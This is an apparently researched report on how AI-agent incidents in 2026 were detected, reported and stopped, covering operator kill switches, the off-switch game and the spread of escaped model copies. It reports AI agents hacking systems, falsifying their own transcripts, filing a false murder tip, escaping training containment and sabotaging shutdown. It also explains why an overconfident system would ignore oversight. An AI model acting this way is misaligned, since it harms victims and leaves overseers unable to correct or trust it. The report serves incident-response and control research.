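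The investigators found the evidence hard to use. There was far too much for three people to read, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents that they call "often-unreliable". They had planned only one visit but went back twice, once to settle questions about how OpenAI had put the data together and once to get a more complete set. Even then, a small fraction of the relevant activity was missing. In roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts they evaluated, the agent had falsified part of the record of its own actions. All the falsification they saw was on a small scale, so it probably didn't affect the main findings. But because agents can falsify their transcripts, an investigator should check them against records that the agents couldn't alter.

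Their independence also had limits. They examined data that OpenAI had assembled, their remit didn't cover OpenAI's own investigation, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. They say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where the report notes it. Their independent reading of OpenAI's evidence is much better than OpenAI's word alone, but it can't show whether OpenAI searched everywhere it should have.

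### Victims who noticed nothing

Hugging Face at least knew that somebody had broken in. In the other 2026 cases with reasonably clear dates, the victim learned of the event from the company whose AI had caused it.

Early on 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. It tried and failed to get non-public data from one government agency, then succeeded at the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister released to parliament in November.

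Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, didn't notice the breach. OpenAI found it during a review of billions of old training and evaluation runs, and its security team had written it up by 12 August. At 2.42 am on 10 September, OpenAI emailed Services Australia's address for security tips from the public. Staff found the email almost 36 hours later, in a daily sweep of the inbox on Friday afternoon. They began checking it on Monday and confirmed the weakness in the portal on Tuesday 15 September. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report* records that they reported it the same day to the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence agency. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email arrived.

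The victim didn't have to trace this breach, because the email stated that an OpenAI model had got in, described what the model had read and offered supporting evidence. Confirming the weakness still took five days, including a weekend, because an unexpected email claiming to reveal a security hole needs checking before anyone acts on it. A phone call to somebody senior would probably have been quicker. Mynavi News' *OpenAIのAIエージェント、オーストラリア政府の医療統計ポータルに不正アクセス* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, met Australia's deputy prime minister on 1 September, about three weeks after the company learned of the breach, and didn't mention it.

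OpenAI found no sign that its agent had seen patient records, so the harm was small, but the government's failure to notice the breach is still worrying. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the official investigation will examine why government systems missed it. Part of the reason may be that the visit was short and the portal exists to answer questions from outsiders, so an unusual request can easily pass for an ordinary one.

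In the Philadelphia case, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's models, sent in a tip about an unsolved murder through a police website, without breaking into any system. In the tip, sent at 11.27 p.m. on 18 July, it claimed to remember a person who matched the description. According to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*, the model was making up example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carrying them out. Anthropic had told it not to log in, enter personal data or submit anything destructive, but hadn't told it to avoid forms.

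The Philadelphia police's system flagged the false homicide tip as spam, so it never reached detectives. This prevented harm, but it also left the police with no reason to ask who had written the tip. According to the police account in CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*, Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, stopped the automated testing that had produced it, and told the police on 7 October. The testing could therefore have continued for ten weeks after the tip was sent, even though Anthropic only needed to know about the tip to stop it.

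Google's case is the least clear. Mynavi News reports that on 18 September Google confirmed that its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems without permission during a safety test in May. The figure of "about four months" is the time from the test to this confirmation, which is between 110 and 140 days depending on the day in May. Google could have noticed long before it confirmed the intrusion publicly. It might have spotted the problem within hours and told the three companies privately, or it might have found out in September.

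### Slow to notice, or slow to tell

The table separates two failings that a single figure for delay would combine. The operator may not know what its system did, or it may know but not yet have told the victim.

| Case | Date of event | Days until the operator knew | Further days until the victim heard | Basis for the dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11 July | 9 | 0 | OpenAI's technical report; Dubach for the entry date |
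| Medicare portal | 19 June | 54 | 29 | Government documents, in Information Age |
| Philadelphia tip | 18 July | 72 | 9 | Police statement, in CBS News |
| Google's test | May | unclear | unclear (110 to 140 in all, to public confirmation) | Press report, in Mynavi News |

The Medicare total is 83 days, one fewer than the 84 usually quoted. The breach happened on 18 June in America, which was 19 June in Australia, and the usual figure counts from the American date to an end date in Australian time.

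In both the Medicare and Philadelphia cases, the operator took longer to discover what had happened than to inform the victims. If a law had required both companies to inform victims within three days of finding out, the Medicare delay would have fallen from 83 days to 57, and the Philadelphia delay only from 81 to 75. A company can't report what it hasn't noticed, so most of the improvement would have to come from better monitoring.

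The shorter delay still matters because OpenAI knew about a hole in a government server for 29 days before the server's owner did, and anyone else who found it in that time could have used it too. A company may have good reason to wait, since reporting too early may send a victim looking for the wrong thing. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of slides from the agency's workshop in May, includes a warning against deadlines that leave no time for thorough analysis. But a first notice can be short. A message such as "One of our agents got into your portal on 19 June, and we're still finding out what it did" would have let Services Australia start work a month earlier.

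Some incidents become public only because a third party exposes them. Earlier in 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents took over a German wiki site. Nolan (2026) writes in Fortune that OpenAI confirmed this only after the news agency Reuters reported it, and that unnamed employees told Reuters they had known for weeks. OpenAI also submitted an incident report to European Union regulators, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Files EU Report After AI Agents Hijacked German Website* (2026). The table can include only incidents that somebody noticed and made public.

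### When people are behind the attack

When people use a company's hosted model in an attack, the company may be the first to notice, because every request passes through its computers. Anthropic described such a case on 13 November 2025, in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*. It had detected suspicious activity on its service in mid-September. Over the next ten days, its staff worked out the extent of the operation, banned accounts as they identified them, notified affected organisations and coordinated with the authorities.

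Anthropic claimed that a group sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude against roughly 30 organisations and had got into a small number of them. It estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, while people stepped in for a few important decisions. Some security researchers complained that the company hadn't published the technical details others would need to look for the same intruders or check the claims.

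Anthropic had much less left to trace than Hugging Face did in July, because when it noticed the activity it already knew that an AI was involved and that the AI was its own model, Claude. It still had to identify the people behind the accounts and the organisations they were attacking. The ten days are counted from detection, though, and the intrusions must have begun earlier. Banning the accounts cut off the group's access to Claude, but its members could carry on with another tool. If they had been using an open-weight model on their own machines, no developer would have seen the requests, and the victims would have had to find the intrusions themselves.

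Victims often learn of an attack from someone else. In the cases that Mandiant, a security firm owned by Google, investigated in 2024, 57 per cent of victims first heard of the intrusion from an outsider, according to its yearly report, *M-Trends 2025*. Intruders spent a median of 11 days in a network before anyone detected them. The median was 10 days when the victim discovered the intrusion and 26 days when an outsider reported it.

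By that standard, Hugging Face was quick to notice its attacker, taking about two days, though the attacker could take thousands of actions in that time. This is only one case, and a technology company that already used AI to sort its alerts is hardly a typical victim. Mandiant's figures also leave out intrusions that nobody ever discovered, so detection is probably slower than they suggest. The Medicare delay isn't directly comparable, because Mandiant counts the time an intruder spends inside, whereas the agent seems to have come and gone within about an hour. By the next day, the victim could have discovered the intrusion only from a record of it, which it never found.

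The comparison matters for the timing condition because the median was already days long when people did most of the work by hand. If an agent can finish in an afternoon what used to take a human team a week, more of the damage will be done by the time a victim detects the intruder, even if detection is as fast as before.

### Missing evidence

Several presentations at NIST's workshop covered what investigators lack. Slides from Carnegie Mellon University (2026) list three difficulties. First, an AI system's behaviour depends heavily on where and how it is deployed, so a failure in one place may not recur in another. Second, failures can arise at many points in a system's life, including when its developer updates the data or retrains the model. Third, the underlying cause is hard to work out by observing the system from outside.

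The second of these makes evidence hard to preserve. To investigate an AI incident, police may need the same version of the model with the same instructions and tools, and an operator that has since retrained or replaced the model may no longer have them. Even if a victim preserves its own logs perfectly, it still lacks the evidence the operator holds. The later the victim discovers the attack, the more likely that evidence is to be gone.

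The NIST slides also distinguish reporting an incident from responding to one. Reporting means formally notifying a public authority after the event, mostly to keep it informed. Responding means containing the incident and recovering from it while it is still happening. The slides caution against assuming that a duty to report can replace the ability to respond. In Australia, for example, the notification arrived but sat unread in an inbox for a day and a half. At the workshop, NIST proposed to start with two projects, one to update existing cybersecurity guidance for attacks on AI systems and the other to recommend how to respond when people misuse AI or it malfunctions. The Medicare breach would not fit neatly into either, because it was an ordinary intrusion for Services Australia and a malfunction for OpenAI, and each needed records that the other held.

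METR is asking AI companies to keep track of incidents in which their agents do things users didn't want, get out of a test environment or make up results, and to let independent researchers lead or review the investigations of the worst ones. It has collected 44 such cases from the big AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. The researchers could run the models involved and analyse their training data, which would make it easier to explain an attack after somebody has traced it to a company. A victim like Hugging Face on 16 July, which had 17,000 events but didn't know who the attacker was, would still need a quick way to ask every large developer whether the attacker was theirs, and each developer would have to be able to search its own records well enough to answer.

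## Deciding to stop a system and stopping it on the operator's own computers

When an operator suspects that one of its own agents is doing harm, it has to decide what to do and then stop the agent. Stopping an agent on the operator's own computers is mostly an engineering problem. The decision is often harder, because whoever decides seldom knows yet whether the alert is real, and stopping the agent costs money whether it is or not.

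### When a stop is worth its cost

Stopping is worthwhile when

probability that the alert is real × harm averted > cost of stopping.

The harm averted is the damage that stopping the system now would prevent. It excludes damage the system has already done and damage that would continue even if the system were stopped.

Suppose a stop costs $2 million in idle computers and late work, and 4 per cent of alerts are real, as with the imaginary monitor of Anthropic's evaluation runs. Stopping is then worthwhile if it averts more than $50 million of harm when the attack is real ($2 million ÷ 0.04). Stopping for all 147 alerts in the queue would cost $294 million and end six real attacks, or $49 million per attack. The difference from $50 million is due to rounding.

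With the cost of a stop held at $2 million, the threshold depends on how good the alerts are:

| Share of alerts that are real | Harm averted above which a stop pays |
|---|---|
| 0.4 per cent | $500 million |
| 4 per cent | $50 million |
| 30 per cent | $6.7 million |
| 80 per cent | $2.5 million |

An operator can also lower the threshold by making a stop cheaper. If it can freeze a single run for half an hour at a cost of $20,000 (another invented figure), the pause is worth the money when it would avert more than $500,000 of harm, even if only 4 per cent of alerts are real. Staff can investigate during the half-hour, and by the time they have to decide about the $2 million stop, they will probably think the alert is either almost certainly false or much more likely than 4 per cent to be real. A quick, reversible pause is therefore useful even to a company that is very reluctant to lose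 computing time.

The harm averted is the hardest of these quantities to estimate. When an agent has just reached the internet, it will most likely do little harm, but there may be a small chance of a disaster. A 1 per cent chance of $10 billion in damage adds $100 million to the expected harm. An operator that considers only the most likely outcome will leave this out and nearly always decide to wait.

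### Why people wait

Even an operator with good estimates has reasons to hesitate. The company pays the whole cost of stopping, but much of the harm may fall on outsiders, as it did with Hugging Face. If the company expects to bear only a tenth of the harm, its threshold in the example rises from $50 million to $500 million. The engineer on duty faces a similar imbalance, because they will have to explain halting a healthy run but not ignoring a false alert, and most alerts are false.

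The harm that a stop could still prevent shrinks while staff wait, yet waiting also seems sensible at any given moment because ten more minutes would bring more information. Suppose a real attack would do $100 million of damage, spread evenly over five hours, and a stop costs $2 million. At the start, with a 4 per cent chance that the alert is real, a stop is worth an expected $4 million, so staff should stop. After three hours, only $40 million of the damage is still to come. If staff have learned nothing in the meantime, a stop is now worth $1.6 million, less than it costs, and by the same rule they should carry on, only because they waited.

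Sometimes nobody is sure who may shut a system down. IT Brew's *Why an AI 'kill switch' is complicated* discusses whether the vendor or the customer's chief information officer should decide when AI is part of a company's business software. The vendor may see the same fault at many customers, which a single customer can't, but only the customer knows what a shutdown would break in its own business. MeriTalk reports that participants in NIST's workshop stressed the need for clear responsibilities across vendors and their partners.

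Poor information also makes a stop more disruptive. Japan's AI Safety Institute (Japan AISI) warns that an organisation that can't tell how far an incident extends may suspend a whole system unnecessarily. Staff who expect that much disruption will presumably be slower to order a stop.

OpenAI writes in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that its stricter security standards have "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research". It also estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing used by the models being monitored.

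But interrupting a model doesn't necessarily waste the computing allocated to it. The Next Web's *OpenAI's chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* reports that OpenAI moved its Astra models into more secure environments in August. Those models' computing allocation fell by 59.2 per cent over the following week, but about 85 per cent of the freed computing went to other models, so the total barely changed.

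If the same were true of the $2 million stop, the real loss would be $300,000 and the threshold would fall from $50 million to $7.5 million. That estimate is too optimistic for an emergency, because staff can't find other work for thousands of chips in a few minutes. The replacement work is also probably less valuable, or the company would already have been doing it. Still, a company that counts all interrupted computing as lost will overestimate the cost of stopping.

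### Rules agreed beforehand

Most of these questions are easier to settle before an incident. Saul (2026), who manages the team at Amazon Web Services that helps customers with security incidents, told NIST's workshop that organisations should draw up a decision tree in advance, covering what they can isolate without breaking their live services and the consequences of doing nothing. He writes in his slides that the teams that respond well "did the governance work when it was boring", and he attributes good responses to preparation more than speed.

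OpenAI published a rule of this kind on 18 August 2026. When its monitoring system identifies a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. If they can't conclusively determine within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

Under OpenAI's rule, a team that can't decide whether to stop a system has to stop it, whereas without a rule the team would leave it running. Anyone who wants to continue has to prove that the alert is false. The rule also gives the team at most half an hour to decide, and it protects engineers who stop a healthy run, because they were following policy.

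The rule causes some unnecessary pauses. OpenAI limits these by applying the rule only to the most serious alerts, so it doesn't cover a dangerous attack that produces a mid-level alert.

Such a rule might not have helped with the alert of 27 June, which OpenAI's staff put down to an ordinary hacking test. OpenAI acknowledged in its technical report that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. But the staff might well have considered their explanation conclusive, in which case the rule would have let the run continue.

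### The training run of 20 September 2026

OpenAI's new arrangements had their first known test a month later. An unreleased model in training was working on a search task about someone who had published a blog post. It wasn't supposed to have access to the live internet, but it found a gap in the restrictions and contacted a public chatbot. After confirming that the connection worked, it sent 18 more questions, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

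TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and that a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The run should then have stopped automatically, but it continued until somebody stopped it by hand about two and a half hours later. Business Standard counts that delay from the acknowledgement, so the whole response took up to 168 minutes (15 + 3 + 150), nearly 90 per cent of it after a person had seen the alert.

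OpenAI's explanation, quoted by NDTV, is that the failure of the automatic stop caused "confusion around whether it should have been stopped". Staff may have assumed that the automatic stop would have ended the run if necessary. If so, having an automatic stop was worse than having none on this occasion, because people were relying on it to make the decision for them.

The August rule should have ended the confusion. If this alert had the highest priority, staff had 30 minutes to show it was false, which they couldn't have done because it was true.

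The delay did little damage. OpenAI called the incident "a lot less severe" than some of its previous ones. Even in July, a response within 168 minutes would have been quick enough to stop the agents, which took about 76 hours to get from the open internet to Hugging Face's secrets. But an attack that did its damage within the first hour would have succeeded.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, was faster in a similar case. On 28 July it found that an OpenAI model had used real outside accounts and services during a hacking exercise. According to OpenAI, the institute stopped the related evaluations, isolated the machines and contained the activity within about an hour of detection. In September, the time from alert to stop was 153 minutes.

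Kahn (2026) points out in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that the September run was the first case of unauthorised internet access OpenAI had reported since it strengthened its safeguards in August. It may not have been the only one, he adds, because Transluce, an AI research firm, had found evidence that an OpenAI agent might have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on 19 and 20 September. OpenAI hadn't answered his questions about this. If a different agent was responsible, stopping the search run would not have stopped it, so an operator that catches one agent misbehaving has good reason to check the others.

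### A stop within 35 seconds

On 9 November 2026 OpenAI announced Control Room, a central system for stopping jobs on its research computers. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, explains that a job needs authorisation from Control Room each time it requests output from a model. When a person or a monitoring system orders a stop, Control Room withdraws the authorisation and the model produces nothing more for that job. This takes at most 35 seconds, and OpenAI is trying to reduce the delay to zero.

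Control Room can stop a job without relying on the job's own code. OpenAI's researchers frequently change that code, so a stop that depended on it would be easy to break by accident.

According to CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research*, the job's program may keep running after the stop, but it can't get more output from the model. Presumably it could still finish an action the model had already chosen.

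If Control Room becomes unavailable, the research computers deny every request for model output. This is the safer way to fail, because an attacker gains nothing by disabling the switch. But one fault can halt all the research that depends on these models, and staff may be tempted to build a way around the switch. Control Room covers only research, and OpenAI has separate means of taking down the models it offers to customers.

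The 35 seconds begin when Control Room receives the order to stop, so they exclude the time spent noticing a problem and deciding what to do. If staff had given the order in September as soon as they acknowledged the alert, Control Room would have ended the run in less than 19 minutes. If they had spent the same two and a half hours in confusion, the run would have ended after 168 minutes and 35 seconds. It isn't clear how much of the delay was due to confusion rather than the mechanical failure, so nobody outside OpenAI can say how much time Control Room would have saved.

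Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions by the July agents over roughly four days, an average of three a minute. At that rate, agents could take about two more actions in 35 seconds and 500 in 168 minutes. Making the decision faster could therefore prevent many more actions than eliminating the last 35 seconds, though agents may work in bursts far above the average rate.

Stopping an agent also doesn't undo what it has already done, and NDTV notes that Control Room doesn't prevent a model from attempting something risky.

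All the evidence that Control Room works comes from OpenAI. CIOL notes that the company has published no independent test results, and no figures for how often it has used Control Room or how many false alerts have led to a stop. Frequent stops caused by false alerts would give researchers a reason to ask for exemptions.

### Switches for organisations that use agents

Most organisations that run agents didn't develop them and have nothing like Control Room. CrowdStrike, an American cybersecurity company, now sells these organisations an "AI Kill Switch". Cybernews' *CrowdStrike says it's now able to shut down rogue AI agents* reports that the product lets a security team shut down an agent, keep it from restarting and cut off its access to the organisation's network.

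Ariel Parnes, a co-founder of another security company, Mitiga, told Cybernews that such a switch is a brake, and "a brake doesn't tell you when to press it". He thinks the hard part is knowing in time which agent to stop and proving afterwards what it did. Parnes also has products to sell, but the September run supports his view. OpenAI knew which run was at fault within 18 minutes and still took two and a half hours to stop it.

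An agent can also be hard to isolate. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants in the May workshop discussed agents with access to many tools and connected services. Disconnecting one machine may not stop such an agent, because it may still have valid logins elsewhere. The participants therefore wanted more attention to ways of cancelling an agent's credentials and limiting its permissions.

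A specialist at the security company ProCircular told IT Brew that he recommends credentials that expire after a set time. If nobody renews them, the agent loses its access, even if nobody has noticed a problem. Like OpenAI's 30-minute rule, this makes stopping the default. Expiring credentials won't help much against a fast attack, since an agent with a login that lasts a day can do a great deal of damage in an hour. They would be more useful against agents that people have forgotten about.

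### Before, during and after a stop

The fullest official advice on this subject is a set of ten practices for control incidents, which NIST and two other US agencies published in October 2026. The agencies wrote the practices mainly for organisations that train or test agents on long tasks with little supervision, and sorted them into five stages.

Preparation starts from the assumption that agents will often find and exploit weaknesses. According to the National Law Review, the agencies advise operators to give agents only the access they need, build ways to block or terminate them quickly, and practise doing so in drills. Operators should also assess the risks before they start, and go ahead only if senior leaders are satisfied. That makes those leaders responsible for the risk before any alert occurs.

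For detection, the agencies want operators to define what each agent may do, watch its activity at several levels and keep it from interfering with the monitors or their records. They also suggest planting decoys that no agent should ever touch, so one that does has almost certainly exceeded its limits. Decoys would produce far fewer false alarms than a monitor that has to interpret ordinary work, which would make it much easier to decide when to stop an agent.

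In the response stage, an operator should automatically shut down the affected runs and pause similar agents, while preserving the evidence and cancelling any credentials the agents obtained. The Vanguard USA adds that the agencies call for shutdown policies that cover control failures, monitor outages, tampering with monitors and unintended activity. Such a policy would have been useful in September, when the automatic stop failed. If staff had treated that as a control failure, they would have had a clear reason to stop the run by hand.

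A company could most easily undo the work of stopping a system by restarting it too soon. Before restarting, the operator should rebuild from versions it has verified and confirm that its monitors, logs, access limits and shutdown mechanisms work. The National Law Review also lists checking that the strengthened controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying it, and keeping a written record of the remaining risk. A replay tests only the attack the operator already knows about, so passing it is a minimum requirement.

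After an incident during training, the operator must take care that the recovery doesn't reinforce the bad behaviour or teach the model to hide it better. OpenAI decided not to resume training the model from the September run, even though its reward system had correctly penalised what the model did. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an earlier, more ordinary stop, in which the company paused internal access to a long-running model after seeing failures that its tests had missed. Before restoring limited access, the company built new tests, added monitoring of whole tasks and gave users more control.

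In the reporting stage, operators should notify everyone whose systems the agents compromised, including those who weren't the final target. They should meet any legal duty to report, voluntarily share further details with the agencies, and inform the public as early as feasible.

The practices are all voluntary, but the National Law Review expects them to become a benchmark for judging whether a developer behaved reasonably. They could then affect lawsuits and contracts even if no regulator enforces them.

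Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act covers human oversight of "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring or critical infrastructure. Once its rules apply, developers must design these systems so that the people in charge can override them, or bring them to a safe halt with a stop button or similar procedure.

The safe state matters because some systems do harm if they shut off halfway through a task. The article also includes a warning about people's tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. It requires that a person be able to stop the system, but it sets no standard for how sure that person must be and no limit on how long the stop may take. The Act exempts research and testing before a system goes on the market, so Article 14 would not have covered the September run.

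### Matching the response to the danger

All these measures concern an operator stopping its own system. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) offers a framework that extends from that situation to emergencies affecting whole countries. It covers cases in which regaining control is possible but extremely costly, and divides them by whether the AI is deliberately working against people.

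If the loss of control is accidental, Gruetzemacher recommends circuit-breakers, which are automatic interventions that people set up beforehand and can quickly reset. Stock exchanges use them to halt trading during a crash. They suit accidents because the trouble ends once they break the connection that was causing it. An AI that is deliberately resisting can adapt, so against that he recommends a planned series of increasingly severe measures, each of which needs authorisation. The framework gives three classes of severity:

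| Class | If the AI is working against people | If the loss of control is accidental |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Closer monitoring, isolating particular systems, using other AI as a defence | Automatic kill switches, isolated environments, human checkpoints |
| 1 | Shutting down networks, denying computing power, international coordination | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, dividing national networks |
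| 2 | Shutting down power and production, despite catastrophic side effects | Shutdowns across several countries, cutting cross-border links |

The decision rule shows why the top class is so much harder to use. Suppose that cutting off power across a continent would cost $10 trillion (an invented figure), and leaders think there is a 4 per cent chance that the threat is real. To justify the shutdown, the harm averted would have to exceed $250 trillion, roughly twice what the world produces in a year. Leaders would want to be much surer of the threat first, and that takes time. Gruetzemacher proposes investing in food supplies, medicines and backup power, so that an emergency shutdown does less harm and leaders are more willing to order one.

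The framework's main difficulty is that an operator has to know what kind of incident it is facing. In September it would have been hard to tell within half an hour whether the model was working against its operator or just being too persistent with a search task. Gruetzemacher deliberately leaves detection and verification out of the framework, so it offers little help with this.

Operators probably don't need to know whether a system is hostile before they stop it on their own computers. Stopping one job causes little disruption, and a gradual response would give a hostile system warning. Whether the system is hostile matters more in deciding what to do next. Gruetzemacher argues that people shouldn't relax their containment of a hostile system until they have eliminated the threat.

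### Whether a system would accept being stopped

A switch is more dependable if the system it controls has no reason to interfere with it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, used a simple mathematical model to work out when a system would have no such reason. In the model, a system considering an action can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for a person to either allow the action or switch the system off. The system's goal is to do whatever is good for the person, but the system isn't certain what that is.

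Suppose the system believes that its action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.95 and −20 with probability 0.05. Switching itself off is worth 0. If it acts at once, the expected value is

0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × (−20) = 8.5.

If it defers to an overseer who always judges correctly, good actions go ahead and bad ones don't, so the expected value is

0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 0 = 9.5.

Deferring is better by 1, the expected loss that the overseer prevents. A system whose goal is a good result therefore has its own reason to leave the switch alone, because the person may have information that it lacks.

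Real overseers make mistakes. Suppose the overseer errs with probability e, whether the action is good or bad. A good action then survives with probability 1 − e, and a bad one gets through with probability e. Deferring is worth

0.95 × 10 × (1 − e) + 0.05 × (−20) × e = 9.5 − 10.5e.

This is more than 8.5 only if e is below 1 ÷ 10.5, or about 0.095. An overseer who is right nine times out of ten is wrong slightly too often, so the system would do better by ignoring that person.

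How reliable an overseer must be depends on how confident the system is that its action is good. A system that is 99 per cent sure will defer only to someone who errs less than about 2 per cent of the time. At 99.9 per cent, the limit is about 0.2 per cent. So as a system becomes more confident about what people want, it has less reason to let them correct it.

Refusing to defer would be acceptable if the system's confidence were always justified. But suppose the system is 99.9 per cent sure when the true figure is 95 per cent, and its overseer errs 5 per cent of the time. It will refuse to defer and get 8.5 on average, when deferring would have yielded about 9.0. In the model, an overconfident system therefore has the least reason to accept an off switch, even though it is the kind of system that most needs one.

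A more basic objection is that the game assumes the system has the same aim as the person. If the system instead has its own aim, the action might be worth +10 to it whatever the effect on others. Acting at once then brings it 10, while deferring to a perfect overseer brings 9.5, because the overseer will block the action one time in 20. The better the overseer is at recognising harmful actions, the less such a system has to gain by deferring. The game therefore offers no reassurance about a system with its own aims.

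The game also has no penalty for waiting. The advantage of deferring to a perfect overseer is only 1 here, so a delay penalty greater than 1 would outweigh it. Companies use agents largely to avoid waiting for people. The overseer in the game also understands the proposed action, whereas a real one may have to rely on the agent's own account of thousands of steps. A misleading account can raise the overseer's error rate.

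The result is more encouraging when the stakes are high. If the bad outcome is −200 instead of −20, acting at once is worth −0.5, so the system does better by switching itself off, which is worth 0. Deferring is worth 9.5 − 19.5e, which is better than 0 as long as the overseer's error rate, e, is below about 49 per cent. A system that shared people's aims and knew how uncertain it was would accept even quite unreliable oversight of its most dangerous actions. But developers don't yet know how to ensure that a system has those qualities.

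In May 2025, Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, tested whether AI models would allow a shutdown when instructed to, with 100 runs per model. According to Live Science's *OpenAI's 'smartest' AI model was explicitly told to shut down*, three OpenAI models sabotaged the shutdown in some runs (o3 in 7, codex-mini in 12 and o4-mini in 1), while all the other models complied. Palisade suspects that training on mathematics and coding problems had rewarded the three models more for getting around obstacles than for following instructions. If so, they could have resisted shutdown because it would stop them from finishing the task, without any wish to survive.

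Those models are now more than a year old, and the tests were simple, with the shutdown mechanism within the model's reach. An operator can avoid depending on a model's willingness to stop by keeping the mechanism out of its reach, as OpenAI says it has done with Control Room. METR concluded that agents could not keep a rogue deployment running against a high-priority effort to shut it down. That conclusion also didn't depend on the agents' willingness to stop, but it applied only to agents working inside the companies that had built them.

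## Stopping copies that run on other people's computers

OpenAI's Control Room can stop a job on the company's research computers within 35 seconds, but it cannot stop a copy of the same model running elsewhere. An AI model is essentially a large file of parameters, and anyone with the file and enough computing power can run it.

A model can get beyond its developer's reach if someone steals its parameters or if the developer publishes them as an open-weight model. Whoever runs the copies may then use their own computers, hijacked ones or machines rented from a cloud company. The cloud company can switch off a rented machine, but it has many customers and may not know what each one is running.

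Once copies are running in many places, nobody can stop them all at once. Responders have to find each copy, establish who controls the machine it runs on, and persuade or compel that person to shut it down. The machine is often in another country, and copies that responders haven't found may be making more.

### Removing copies faster than they multiply

The arithmetic resembles that of an epidemic. Suppose that the number of copies multiplies by some growth factor each week, and that responders then remove a share of them:

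copies next week = copies this week × growth factor × (1 − share removed).

The number of copies falls only if responders remove copies faster than the survivors replace them, which means the growth factor multiplied by (1 − share removed) must be less than 1.

Suppose there are 1,000 copies, and each week they double and responders then remove 60 per cent. In the first week the number rises to 2,000 and then falls to 800, a fifth fewer than at the start. At that rate, one copy is left after about 31 weeks. If responders remove only 40 per cent, the number grows by a fifth each week and reaches about 285,000 after 31 weeks.

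How much they have to remove depends on how fast the copies multiply:

| Time for the copies to double | Share that responders must remove each week to keep the number steady |
|---|---|
| Four weeks | 16 per cent |
| One week | 50 per cent |
| Half a week | 75 per cent |
| One day | 99.2 per cent |

Slowing the copying can therefore help as much as searching harder. If the 1,000 copies took four weeks to double, responders who removed 60 per cent a week would have one copy left after just over nine weeks.

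These figures hold only if responders keep removing the same share of copies throughout, which they probably won't. They will tend to find the badly hidden copies first, so the remaining copies will be harder to find. Suppose that 900 of the 1,000 copies are easy to find and 100 are hard. All of them double each week, and responders then remove 65 per cent of the easy ones and 15 per cent of the hard ones, or 60 per cent overall in the first week. The total falls to 800 and then to 730, so the response seems to be working after two weeks, even though the number of hard-to-find copies has grown from 100 to 289. The total climbs back to 800 in the third week and passes 1,000 in the fourth.

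Responders also can't easily tell when they have finished. A week without finding a copy could mean that none are left or that the remaining ones are well hidden. If one copy remained and the number doubled every week, there would be about 1,000 after ten weeks. The search therefore has to continue long after the emergency seems to be over, when its cost is hardest to justify.

### What happened with earlier malware

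For decades, security staff have fought software that spreads across computers, with mixed results. WannaCry, a program that locked people's files and demanded a ransom, infected more than 200,000 computers in some 150 countries in May 2017. The outbreak slowed sharply within hours, after a security researcher registered a web address that he had found in the program's code. WannaCry checked that address and stopped if it got an answer. The researcher didn't know that registering the address would have this effect, and defenders can't count on attackers to include such a check.

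Conficker, which appeared in late 2008, infected millions of computers. A coalition of companies and researchers took control of the web addresses through which its makers planned to send it instructions, and the makers eventually abandoned it. Cleaning the infected machines was much less successful, and nearly a million still carried Conficker six years later. Even if 10 million machines had been infected at first, that is an average net fall of less than 1 per cent a week. Few people treated the leftover infections as an emergency, so a determined effort might do better, but the table above gives a required rate of at least 16 per cent a week.

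Emotet was a network of hijacked computers that criminals used to spread other malware. Authorities from eight countries seized control of its servers in January 2021, and that April police used this control to remove Emotet from infected machines. By November, criminals had rebuilt the network.

With both Conficker and Emotet, defenders did best when they cut the infected machines off from the people controlling them. An infected machine that receives no instructions does little harm, so defenders could leave a million of them infected. An AI copy that can decide for itself what to do next wouldn't need instructions, so any that defenders left running could still be dangerous. The earlier cases are therefore too optimistic a guide to stopping such copies.

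### What a copy needs to keep running

In one respect, AI agents should be easier to stop than ordinary malware, which is small and runs on almost anything. In *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet*, Sabin (2026) reports an argument by Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff. Lee argues that an ordinary botnet, a network of hijacked computers under one attacker's control, costs little to keep going, while a swarm of AI agents needs a model and a lot of computing. If the swarm uses a company's hosted model, the company can watch it and cut it off. If it uses an open-weight model, the attacker has to pay for the computing. Lee says that either way, this is a clear constraint that defenders have never had on a botnet.

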